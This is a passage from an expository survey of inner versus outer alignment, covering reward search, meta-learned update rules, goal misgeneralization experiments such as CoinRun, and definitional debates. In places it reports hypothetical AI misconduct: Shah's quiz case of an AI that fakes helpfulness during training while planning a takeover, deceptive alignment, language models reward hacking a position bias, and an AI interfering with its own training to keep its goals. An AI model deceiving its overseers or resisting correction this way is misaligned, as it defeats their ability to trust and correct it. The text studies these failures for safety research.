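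The agents learn by a temporal-difference method with a discount factor of 0.99 and live for 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward function based only on fitness would ignore thirst and assign one number to "hungry" and another to "not hungry". Many reward functions beat the best of that kind, and all of them penalized thirst in a hungry agent. The most successful penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents drank plenty of water but didn't eat often enough when the reward for not being thirsty was too high.

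Even when fitness depends only on eating, it helps to reward other things, partly because the agents have limited time to learn. A small reward for ending thirst helps in the same way as the rewards that designers add for intermediate steps.

Another reason is that a negative reward for hunger and thirst makes the agent explore. An agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever gets a return of −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5. Its estimates start close to 0, so anything it hasn't tried looks better than what it has been doing, and it tries everything. A reward function that gives 0 for hunger doesn't have this effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the simplest fitness-based rewards, which give a positive number for eating and 0 otherwise, did very badly.

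*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis, Sorg and colleagues, 2010) has a more dramatic example. A bird lives in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. At the end of one is a worm, which the bird can't see until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a learned model of the world, but the model bases its predictions only on the present observation, so it keeps predicting food where the bird has found food before.

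The researchers searched over rewards of the form

r = a × satiated + b × (1 − 1/c)

where "satiated" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately. These are the averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each:

| Reward function | a | b | Worms eaten |
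|---|---|---|---|
| Based on fitness alone | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating worms got stuck and ate about one in its life, while the best bird got most of its reward from novelty and ate hundreds.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that giving an agent a reward function that differs from its designer's goal helps because it compensates for the agent's limits. They tested this with a simulated bird whose designer wanted it to eat worms. The bird could always see the worm, and they varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the choice of reward function made no difference. With eight steps or more, the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and no other reward function did better than a reward for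 eating worms. Between these extremes, a different reward function helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward function that differs from its designer's goal.

Singh and colleagues report that the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people. If people fully understood how the world works, they would leave the most descendants by wanting as many as possible. Because their understanding is incomplete, it helps if they also want food and sex for their own sake. This makes contraception easier to explain. People's innate rewards suited ancestors who knew little about reproduction, and those rewards have changed little even though people now understand it very well.

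These results are awkward for both framings, because each finds a failure in the best bird even though the mismatch serves the designer. Under the search framing, the bird is inner misaligned, since its objective is mostly novelty and the selection criterion was worms eaten. Under the reward framing, it has an outer failure, since the designer wants worms eaten but has rewarded wandering. Closing these gaps would cut the bird's intake from about 409 worms to one, so a successful search can favor an objective because it differs from the selection criterion.

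The benefit lasts only as long as the world stays the same. Suppose the next worm always appeared where the last one had been. A bird that stayed put and kept eating would earn 0.147 per step, because it took the same action one step earlier and the novelty term is therefore zero. An action it hadn't taken for ten steps would earn 0.989 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. The bird would have good reason to leave an unlimited supply of food, whereas the bird rewarded only for worms would do very well.

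The same thing can happen when people search for the reward function. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that a reward function can be overfitted to the learning algorithm that designers used while tuning it. They saw signs of this in computational experiments and in a study of experts at work. A reward function that produced good behaviour in one agent may therefore be a poor choice for a more capable one.

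A search is also limited by its list of candidates. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes agrees that trial and error may be the only way to set some numbers in a reward function, and notes that people vary in how strong their innate drives are. But he thinks that if every candidate leads to disaster, no way of choosing between them will help, so the first task is to find a set with some good ones.

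### Learning inside a network's activations

Singh and colleagues wrote the learning algorithm themselves and searched for the reward. In a method called *RL²*, researchers do nearly the opposite. They train a recurrent network by ordinary reinforcement learning on many related tasks, and the network ends up with its own learning procedure.

Suppose that each task has two levers. One gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes from task to task. To do well, the network has to try the levers and use the results to choose between them, rather than always prefer the left one. So at each step it receives its last action and last reward as inputs, and it keeps its memory until the task ends. The outer training adjusts the weights to improve the total reward over whole tasks. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network still finds the better lever in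 a new task because the learning takes place in its activations.

The networks can be small. One in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) had three inputs, for a reward, a left choice and a right choice, and 50 recurrent units each for the actor and the critic. The paper compares such networks with a region of the mouse brain. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* makes a similar comparison with people who played a game in which the payoffs of four levers kept changing.

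Reward changes the network's weights in the outer loop. The network also receives reward as an input in the inner loop, and responds to it only because doing so led to higher reward during training.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike built a definition of inner alignment on this setup in *What is inner alignment?* His only change is that the network receives observations but no rewards during a task, and the training procedure adds up the rewards after the task is over. The network then has to infer from its observations how well it is doing, so it needs an internal stand-in for the reward function. Leike calls the network inner misaligned if this internal reward function doesn't match the desired one on the tasks it is given after training.

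In his toy example, pulling a lever produces a list of numbers instead of a payout, and the hidden reward is a fixed function of that list. Suppose there are two numbers, x and y, and the reward is simply x. In training x and y are always equal, so the network may learn to use their average:

| Lever in a new task | x | y | True reward | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
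| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The network tries both levers and efficiently learns to choose B, because B scores higher on its own estimate of the reward, which is the wrong reward to learn from.

Leike's best real example comes from Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), who trained an agent on mazes that contained a yellow gem. When they then had it choose between a red gem and a yellow star, it consistently went for the star. Leike grants that nobody could expect the agent to know which feature mattered, but he thinks the problem is that it then pursued the wrong goal competently.

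He is fairly optimistic about a remedy. If designers have a reward function that they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the network on those tasks. This reduces the inner problem to one they had to solve anyway for outer alignment. They would also need to notice when the tasks have changed, and to keep the network away from irreversible actions until they have retrained it. He warns that a network can cause the change itself, for example by being so rude to its users that a different kind of user replaces them.

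This definition doesn't fully fit either framing. A search produces the network, as in "Risks from Learned Optimization", but Leike examines a reward function inside the network rather than a plan or a set of values. The closest human equivalent is innate reward, which also came from an outer search and also drives learning within a lifetime. So contraception is an inner failure in roughly Leike's sense, but refusing a drug is not.

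His wording doesn't settle how to classify a network that perfectly copied a wrong training reward. The network's internal reward function doesn't match the "desired" one, but most people would call this an outer failure. The case doesn't arise in his examples because the training reward in them is always correct.

### Evolution as a model of AI development

So far evolution has served as an example of a mismatch. Some researchers also treat it as a forecast of how developers will build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against the forecast. He defines it by three ingredients:

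- An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, runs an automated search for an inner algorithm.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so that people look at the result and don't know how it works.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI, and can think and learn without the outer one.

Evolution has all three ingredients, but Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two. Developers may well use automated search only to tune a few settings in an algorithm they wrote, which would leave out the second ingredient. Or they may build a system that has to keep updating itself to think at all, which would leave out the third. He considers the latter likely and thinks people work this way too, since someone who couldn't learn anything new in the middle of a problem would be like an amnesiac.

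He prefers a different analogy:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code. The gap between fitness and innate reward then corresponds to the gap between what engineers want and the reward function they wrote, which is an outer problem. A person refusing a drug still illustrates an inner problem.

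Part of his case is historical. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tinkered, rather than breeding generations of random machines. Likewise, he says, people invented and wrote every well-known learning algorithm.

He also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as an image classifier, which can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what everything in the world looks like. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and most rest on a few simple principles. Evolution needed decades to test each human genome, and a developer can't wait that long for one step of a search.

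Byrnes expects hard inner alignment problems on either route, and says he has no idea which would be safer.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues against another use of the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Supporters point out that humans were unremarkable apes for a very long time before they became able to travel to the Moon.

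Pope attributes the rapid growth in human capabilities to culture, which let people pass on some of the learning that evolution otherwise discards when an animal dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't give an inner learner billions of learning steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the outer process, so they can't get a similar jump by starting to keep what was learned. Pope still thinks that progress could speed up sharply once AI contributes to AI research, but expects developers to be able to experiment while that happens.

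This is a strong argument about the speed of progress but a weaker one about goals, because a system can end up with an unintended objective whether or not its abilities grow suddenly.

Those who keep the analogy mostly use it for the point about goals. Hubinger and colleagues call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One case is enough for an existence proof, and this one shows that a search that selects for one thing can produce a planner that pursues another. Neither Byrnes nor Pope denies this.

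In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and argue that the criterion used in training doesn't determine what the resulting mind will want. Our ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, so people evolved to like sweet things. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for fitness could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's preferences to be related just as indirectly to its training.

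This argument doesn't depend on how fast the two loops run, so Pope's calculation about brain updates doesn't answer it. A better reply is that developers have far more control than evolution had. Evolution could change a brain only through DNA, which Hubinger and colleagues call an *information funnel*, while gradient descent adjusts each weight directly. Developers can also look inside the system and test it in situations they choose. This should make large mismatches easier to find and correct, but training may still leave some.

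The worm-eating bird example supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the narrow point without relying on biology. Its designers could compute fitness exactly, yet their search still selected a reward for novelty. But Sorg and colleagues found that such gaps between reward and fitness help limited agents and stop helping agents that can plan far enough ahead, so their results don't imply that stronger systems will diverge further from their training criterion.

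### Learning rules found by search

Byrnes's historical argument included a testable remark about research that used learning algorithms to produce other learning algorithms. He said in 2021 that, as far as he knew, this work only adjusted parts of human designs, and that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results.

That was reasonable at the time. A year earlier, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had used only toy environments to search for an update rule, which then achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. They called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions.

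Google DeepMind published a much stronger result, *DiscoRL*, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). *DiscoRL* replaces the handwritten update rule with a neural network, the *meta-network*, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so its targets are useless. Hundreds of agents learn from these targets in parallel, each in its own environment. The researchers then calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjust it accordingly, and repeat.

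The researchers discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and the second, Disco103, using 103 environments. They tested Disco103 on games that were not used in the search, including NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules improved as the researchers added environments, and they matched or beat the best human-designed algorithms on a range of benchmarks, so Byrnes's remark about the state of the art no longer holds.

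His broader forecast has held up better. The DeepMind system has the first ingredient, and in a small way the third, since the finished rule can train new agents after the search has stopped. It has only part of the second, because the search designed the update rule from scratch, but people wrote the reward functions and decided that an agent should have a policy and make predictions. The trained agents play games and are far from general intelligence.

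Cost is still an obstacle, as he predicted. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried the same method with 16 randomly generated environments instead of human-designed games. The budget was too small to include agents that learn from images, and Gaspard leaves open whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that this kind of research is becoming more popular but that few people had compared its methods.

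Byrnes was also right that nobody would easily understand what a search had designed. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the inner workings of Disco103 an uninspected black box. The rule has a memory that lasts for an agent's whole life, and Luo tested what this memory does by resetting it after every update. In a simple game of catching a falling object, the normal rule worked when Luo multiplied all the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. With the resets, it failed for multipliers below 1. It took an experiment to find out how the size of a reward affects learning with Disco103, while a programmer can see this for temporal-difference error from its formula.

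Luo also found that Disco103 recovered less well than DQN, an older algorithm written by people, when the game's controls were suddenly reversed and both algorithms had equally large stores of old experience. DQN led by 0.090 on Luo's measure. A comparison that put Disco103 ahead by 0.516 was misleading because DQN was learning from a larger store, most of which was wrong after the reversal.

A search can produce a program that people can at least read, even if they didn't design it. For example, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which language models help evolve update rules written as executable programs.

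In the terms of "Risks from Learned Optimization", the DeepMind project is meta-optimization, because its search is specifically for a good learning rule. Hubinger and colleagues accept that such a search produces a kind of learned optimizer, but say it isn't the kind that worries them. A mesa-optimizer comes out of a search for something else, such as good play. RL² is closer to that, since its outer training rewards success at the tasks and the learning procedure emerges because it helps the agent succeed. The Disco103 rule isn't a mesa-optimizer, though an agent trained with it could still contain one.

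The definitions based on the reward function need more adjustment. The search scores a rule by how well the agents trained with it perform, not by how accurate their predictions are. The agents also make some predictions that were not given a meaning in advance. Oh and colleagues found that these capture features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices will be. If such predictions influence an agent's behavior, comparing its value function with the return covers only part of what drives that behavior.

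Evolution found both a learning algorithm and a reward function, and the two had to work together. The DeepMind search took its rewards as given and looked for a learning algorithm, while Singh and colleagues took the learning algorithm as given and looked for a reward function. In Byrnes's unlikely scenario, a search finds both together in one tangled black box. The resulting agent could have a gap at every step between its designers' intention and its own values.

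## Whether failures outside the training data count as inner or outer

Both definitions compare what an agent has learned with something its designers chose, and the result depends on which situations are compared. An agent can act in line with its reward function in every training level and then act against it in the next level. Researchers include different situations in the comparison, so they often disagree about whether the same failure is inner or outer.

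### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on computer-generated levels. The layout varied, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

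The reward function had no error, since it would have given a reward of 10 for getting the coin in any position. But running to the right and getting the coin led to the same reward in every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it in the test levels, and randomizing it in a larger share of levels helped more.

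Langosco and colleagues checked whether the agent's critic and policy had learned the same wrong thing. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to assign high value to being next to the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept running right.

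This is an inner failure by Byrnes's definition, because the value function disagrees with the reward function. Yet the critic's error doesn't predict what the agent did. Byrnes has in mind planners that use their value function to choose actions, so their behavior could not differ so easily from what the value function favors. The search-based definition doesn't clearly classify the failure, because Langosco and colleagues didn't test whether the network searches, and they say they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization.

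Shah and colleagues replicated the result in 2022 and found another way to correct the failure. If the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how rare the informative levels can be, using three maze games with a mouse. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests earn reward. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the tempting one, from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore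 not enough in every game.

They also proved that standard training allows this. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of the levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this mouse.

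A method that looks for levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return, and trains the agent on those, did better. In the corner game, every version of this method worked with a share of 1%. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible return, which designers rarely have. In the chest game, a version that had to estimate the best possible return from experience did worse than ordinary training.

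Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar produced a similar failure in language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They trained models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what it would get by guessing. When they trained the same model on the same questions with shuffled options, it got about 67% right. Both runs used the same reward, which was correct every time. Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway, so they could still do the maths. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the reward and the data together didn't determine what a model would learn.

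### Judging over training data or over all data

Hubinger judges an objective over every input the system will ever receive, including those after deployment. A reward for collecting coins passes this test, because an agent that always earned the maximum reward would collect every coin. The failure in CoinRun is therefore not a failure of outer alignment.

John Wentworth argued in 2020 that a common definition of outer alignment implied the opposite. The definition concerned the best policy for the reward:

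π* = argmax over π of E[G | π]

An objective is outer aligned if its optimal policy, π*, does what people want. Wentworth defines π* as the policy that scores best on average over the training situations. Suppose training produces a policy that later misbehaves. If the policy was optimal in training, the failure is outer, because the objective and the training situations were not good enough to rule out misbehavior. If it was not optimal, the failure is inner, because the search missed a better policy. So if outer alignment holds, inner failures can only come from imperfect optimization.

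On this view, the CoinRun failure is an outer failure, assuming the agent was optimal in training, where the coin was always at the end. Deceptive alignment is also an outer failure if the deceptive agent gets the best possible score in training, whereas Hubinger classifies it as inner. Wentworth reserves "inner" for cases where an optimizer exploits a weakness in the search. His biological example is a gene that raises its own chance of passing from parent to child, and so survives even though it makes the animal slightly less fit. By this standard, contraception isn't an inner failure.

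Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that training is never identical to deployment, so in practice nearly every problem would be an outer one. He argued that most plausible disasters involve an AI that gains abilities or opportunities it lacked in training. Wentworth answered that designers don't need identical conditions, only a training procedure that is robust to the changes that matter, for example because the system learns causes instead of correlations. He was also willing to divide his outer problem into choosing the right objective and generalizing well, after which much of the remaining dispute was about terminology.

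Wentworth's rule has an odd consequence in the mouse experiments. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that ignores cheese is optimal in training, so its later failure is outer. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 100,000, the same mouse is very slightly suboptimal, so its failure is due to imperfect optimization and would count as inner if its network contains an optimizer. Wentworth could reply that better optimization would eventually correct the mouse only in the second case. That is true in principle, but in the dish game, training for substantially longer made the mouse only slightly more robust.

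Judging over all data has a difficulty too, which Wentworth illustrated with medical scans. Suppose patients with and without cancer can produce the same image. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 60% of patients with that image have cancer, and at the hospital that uses the system, 30% do. The best label is "cancer" at the first hospital and "no cancer" at the second. For the combined data, the best label depends on how many scans each hospital contributes, so "all data" is imprecise until someone specifies the proportions. Hubinger replied that he wanted a definition that set generalization aside, and that for reinforcement learning one could use the environment the system encounters during its existence. This works as a definition, but nobody can check whether a system meets it until the system has finished running.

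A definition that judges the reward function only on training data is easier to check but can miss disasters. Rohin Shah gives the example of a reward function that awards 100 points for stepping in lava, when no training level contains lava. The reward function makes no mistakes in training, so it passes the outer check. When the agent later meets lava, it walks in. This is the behaviour the reward function rewards, so the agent passes the inner check too. In the same discussion, Shah preferred to define the inner problem as getting good behaviour after deployment, with good rewards in training only a means to that.

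### From the reward function's verdict to the cause

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, begins with what can happen when designers put a trained policy into a new environment and don't train it further:

- It behaves incompetently, which is a failure of capability.
- It competently does what the designers want, so it is aligned.
- It competently does something they don't want and gets high reward by the original reward function. This is an outer failure.
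- It competently does something they don't want and gets low reward by the original reward function. This is an inner failure.

Running past the coin in CoinRun is an inner failure by this rule, since the agent gets no reward for it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from badly specified rewards in the same way.

The rule needs a test of competence. Langosco and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent's path through the environment is more probable if the agent pursues one of a list of goals or if it is a mechanical device that pursues none. On a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to where its goal used to be, and about 7% to a policy that got stuck when it started from a new position. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that the list of goals is hard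 to choose.

The rule also needs a reward function that is meaningful in the new environment. In the maze experiment that Leike cites, the agent had to choose between an object with the shape of its training goal and one with the goal's colour, and it chose the colour. A reward function that rewards only the original goal would give no reward for either object. The choice is a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape and not the colour, which can't be determined from the reward function. Ngo expects this problem to get worse as the new environment differs more from the old one, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function.

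He therefore revises his rule to classify failures by their main cause. A failure is outer if that cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner if it was the policy's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to generalize in some ways rather than others. One could try to measure this by asking how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if the policy's tendency to misbehave was so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have prevented it.

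The line between inner and outer failures moves as techniques improve. If designers learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity, more failures will count as outer. Ngo likes this feature of the definition because outer failures are easier to see and fix.

Ngo's two causes don't include the choice of training situations. In CoinRun, the researchers corrected the agent by changing the levels, without correcting any rewards or changing the network or the learning algorithm. Mishra and colleagues likewise got a much better model by shuffling the answers. Anyone who uses Ngo's rule has to decide whether the choice of training situations belongs with the rewards, which is close to Wentworth's view, or with the way the system generalizes.

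Ngo's preferred version applies the same question to an agent's goals instead of its behaviour. He defines goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with the agent's estimates of how good those outcomes are. Misaligned goals are an outer failure to the extent that different rewards in training could have prevented them. Researchers might measure such a goal by checking where the agent's estimates rise, as with the CoinRun critic, whose estimates rose near the wall and not near the coin. But the policy ran on past the wall, so knowing what an agent's estimates track may not be enough to predict what it will do.

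### The maze with green cells

The alignment researcher Rauno Arike compared several of these definitions using a system that has to find its way out of a maze. Every training maze has a green cell immediately to the left of the exit, and some have other green cells too. The system learns to look for a green cell and step to the right. If that doesn't get it out of the maze, it tries another green cell. Arike assumes that it does this by searching, so it counts as a mesa-optimizer.

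This works for as long as every exit has a green cell beside it. In a maze where the exit has none, the system may go on searching forever. Arike also considered a version in which some training mazes lacked the green cell, but the designers stopped training early because the system did well enough. In a last case, the system doesn't search at all. It copies itself until the copies fill the maze and one of them happens to be at the exit, which fails when the mazes get too large. Arike didn't include Ngo's rules, but they are easy to add:

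| Situation | Hubinger | Wentworth | Shah | Ngo, by reward | Ngo, by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mazes have the green cell by the exit | No failure | No failure | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| Only the training mazes all have it | Inner | Outer | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Some training mazes lack it too, but training stopped early | Inner | Inner | Unclear | Inner | Unclear |
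| The system copies itself, and later mazes are too large | Not inner, but not objective robust | Outer | Inner | Inner | Inner |

The second and third rows describe the same system getting lost in the same kind of maze. Wentworth classifies the two failures differently because the training data differ. Arike finds this a little counterintuitive but sees the reason for it, since the same objective can lead to completely different behaviour on different data. Shah's broad definition is hard to apply to the third row because the mazes after deployment are no different from those in training. Ngo's causes don't fit that row well either, because the rewards were correct and the system might have learned to find every exit if its designers had trained it for longer.

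Under the reward framing, the second and third rows are both inner failures if the system has a value function that rates green cells too highly, because the reward function gives reward only for leaving the maze.

### A quiz for alignment researchers

In January 2023, Shah published the results of a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The quiz described an AI that writes *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers review each one, and if they judge it useful, they merge it into the program and the AI gets a reward. In training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. Shah asked whether this was an outer failure, an inner failure, or ambiguous.

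He then described the case again, this time giving the AI a motive. The AI had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the failure outer when the story left out the motive, and almost all of them called it inner when the story included it. But the longer story is one way the shorter one could have happened. If the failure is clearly inner once we know the motive, then before we know it the failure can be inner or ambiguous, but not clearly outer.

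It isn't hard to find a rule that gives consistent answers. The trouble is that there are several:

| Rule | No motive given | Deceptive motive given |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the farms would earn, if the reward is for a click on "merge" | Outer | Outer |
| Ask what the farms would earn, if the reward is for code that a programmer judges useful | Inner | Inner |
| Ask whether the rewards in training went to the right actions | Inner | Inner |
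| Ask whether the rewards in training went to the right actions done for the right reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| The majority of the researchers | Outer | Inner |

The first two rules disagree because the training data doesn't distinguish between a click and a sincere judgement, since programmers clicked only when the code was useful. Under the last of the four rules, deception is an outer failure because the programmers rewarded an action done for a bad reason, even though they couldn't have known the reason was bad.

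Byrnes commented that both versions are inner failures, in line with his way of sorting failures under behaviour-only reward.

Shah suggested that people were responding to how he told the story. The shorter version mentions only the training process, which sounds "outer", while the fuller version describes what the model was thinking, which sounds "inner". Others may treat deception as inner by definition. Shah also considered a more charitable explanation, though he thought it unlikely. Someone might call the shorter version outer because they think a deceptive motive is improbable, then change their answer when they hear about one. One reader said they had reasoned roughly this way, which would make their answers consistent. The quiz was a small, informal poll, and the researchers quickly changed their minds when they discussed it, so it's better evidence that the words mislead people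 than that the researchers had no clear ideas.

### Rewards that nobody ever gave

Some of the rules above classify a failure by the reward that the reward function would have given in a situation that never came up in training. Another reader of Shah's post thought this made no sense, because a reward that the AI never received had no effect on the AI and so can't be part of why it failed.

For example, suppose two teams each want a CoinRun agent that collects coins. One team's reward function gives 10 for reaching the coin, and the other's gives 10 for reaching the last square before the wall, whether or not a coin is there. In training the coin is always on that square, so the two agents receive the same rewards at the same moments. If the teams also use the same random numbers, they end up with identical networks. In a test level, both agents run past a coin to the last square before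 the wall. The first team's reward function would give nothing for this, so the failure is inner by Ngo's first rule. The second team's would give 10, so the failure is outer, even though the agents are identical.

Shah himself complained that this reward is often unknown, especially when people give the feedback. The same reader replied that one can run the reward function on the new situation or ask those people. But someone who has to merge pull requests in a farm will click the button, and it isn't obvious whether the "real" reward is that click or the judgement they would give if they were free.

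Even a clear answer doesn't explain how the agent came to fail, but it can help predict what will correct the agent. Suppose both teams put the coin in random places in some of their training levels and train again. The first team's agent will probably learn to collect coins, as Langosco and colleagues found. The second team's agent will keep running to the wall, because that still earns the full reward, so its team has to rewrite the reward function first. The hypothetical reward can therefore be useful even though it doesn't identify causes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method depends on it, since they assume that the reward function is reliable in rare levels once the search has found them.

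The argument about causes doesn't hold for a planner that applies its reward function to the outcomes it predicts, because the reward assigned to a situation that has never occurred can affect what the agent does. Most of the agents in this debate plan with a learned value function instead, and the argument does hold for them.

An agent that keeps learning after deployment eventually receives the missing rewards. Shah handles this by picking a moment, counting everything before it as training and everything after it as deployment, and then applying the usual test. For a catastrophe, the moment would be when the AI starts to carry out its plan. The same argument applies to each decision, because the agent hasn't yet received the reward for that decision and only earlier rewards can have shaped it. This matters mainly for actions that the agent can't undo.

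Ngo asks instead how easily further rewards change the agent's goals. If a little feedback would have corrected the agent, its designers could have prevented the bad outcome by giving better rewards during deployment, and he calls this an *online outer alignment failure*. If the goals would change little even after a great deal of feedback, the cause is earlier rewards or the agent's inductive biases. He regards the concept as a spectrum, with no natural boundary between goals that take 10 updates to change and goals that take 100,000. One reader of his post doubted that feedback would matter in the most important cases, because an AI that didn't want its goals updated would interfere with its own training.

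*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence on how long old goals last. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on another target. They tested the agents in 276 kinds of maze with two objects each, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

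After the second stage, the agents still valued features of their first target, even if those features no longer earned reward. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new features of the second target. Swapping the stages could significantly change what the agents ended up valuing.

These results fit the argument about missing rewards quite well. In the runs where Brown and Young observed this, the second-stage maze contained only the new target, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing features that the new target lacked. More training doesn't remove an old goal if it never puts the agent in a situation where pursuing that goal reduces its reward. The agents were small and the mazes simple, and the experiment doesn't show whether a goal would persist under repeated penalties.

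### Parts of a plan instead of kinds of failure

Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort every failure into inner and outer. A few cases are clear, such as the boat that circles for points in Coast Runners (specification gaming) and the agent that runs past the coin (goal misgeneralization), but most real failures will be mixtures. If 1% of the training rewards were wrong and the system also generalized badly, no rule determines how many rewards must be wrong for the failure to count as outer, and there may be no single root cause.

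Shah thinks the two ideas are more useful for organizing a plan to build an aligned AI. Designers would decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that gives it for any situation and action. Then they would look for new situations in which the AI would behave badly, and correct the behaviour by adding those situations to the training data or by changing the network's architecture so that it generalizes differently. Building the feedback process is roughly the outer problem, and searching for bad behaviour in new situations is roughly the inner one. He would still avoid the two terms and talk instead about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data and what the AI knows that its overseers don't.

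Whether a problem counts as inner or outer depends largely on what the designers count as good feedback. If they want to reward only good actions done for good reasons, checking the AI's thinking for signs of deception is part of building the feedback process, although most people would call that work inner alignment.

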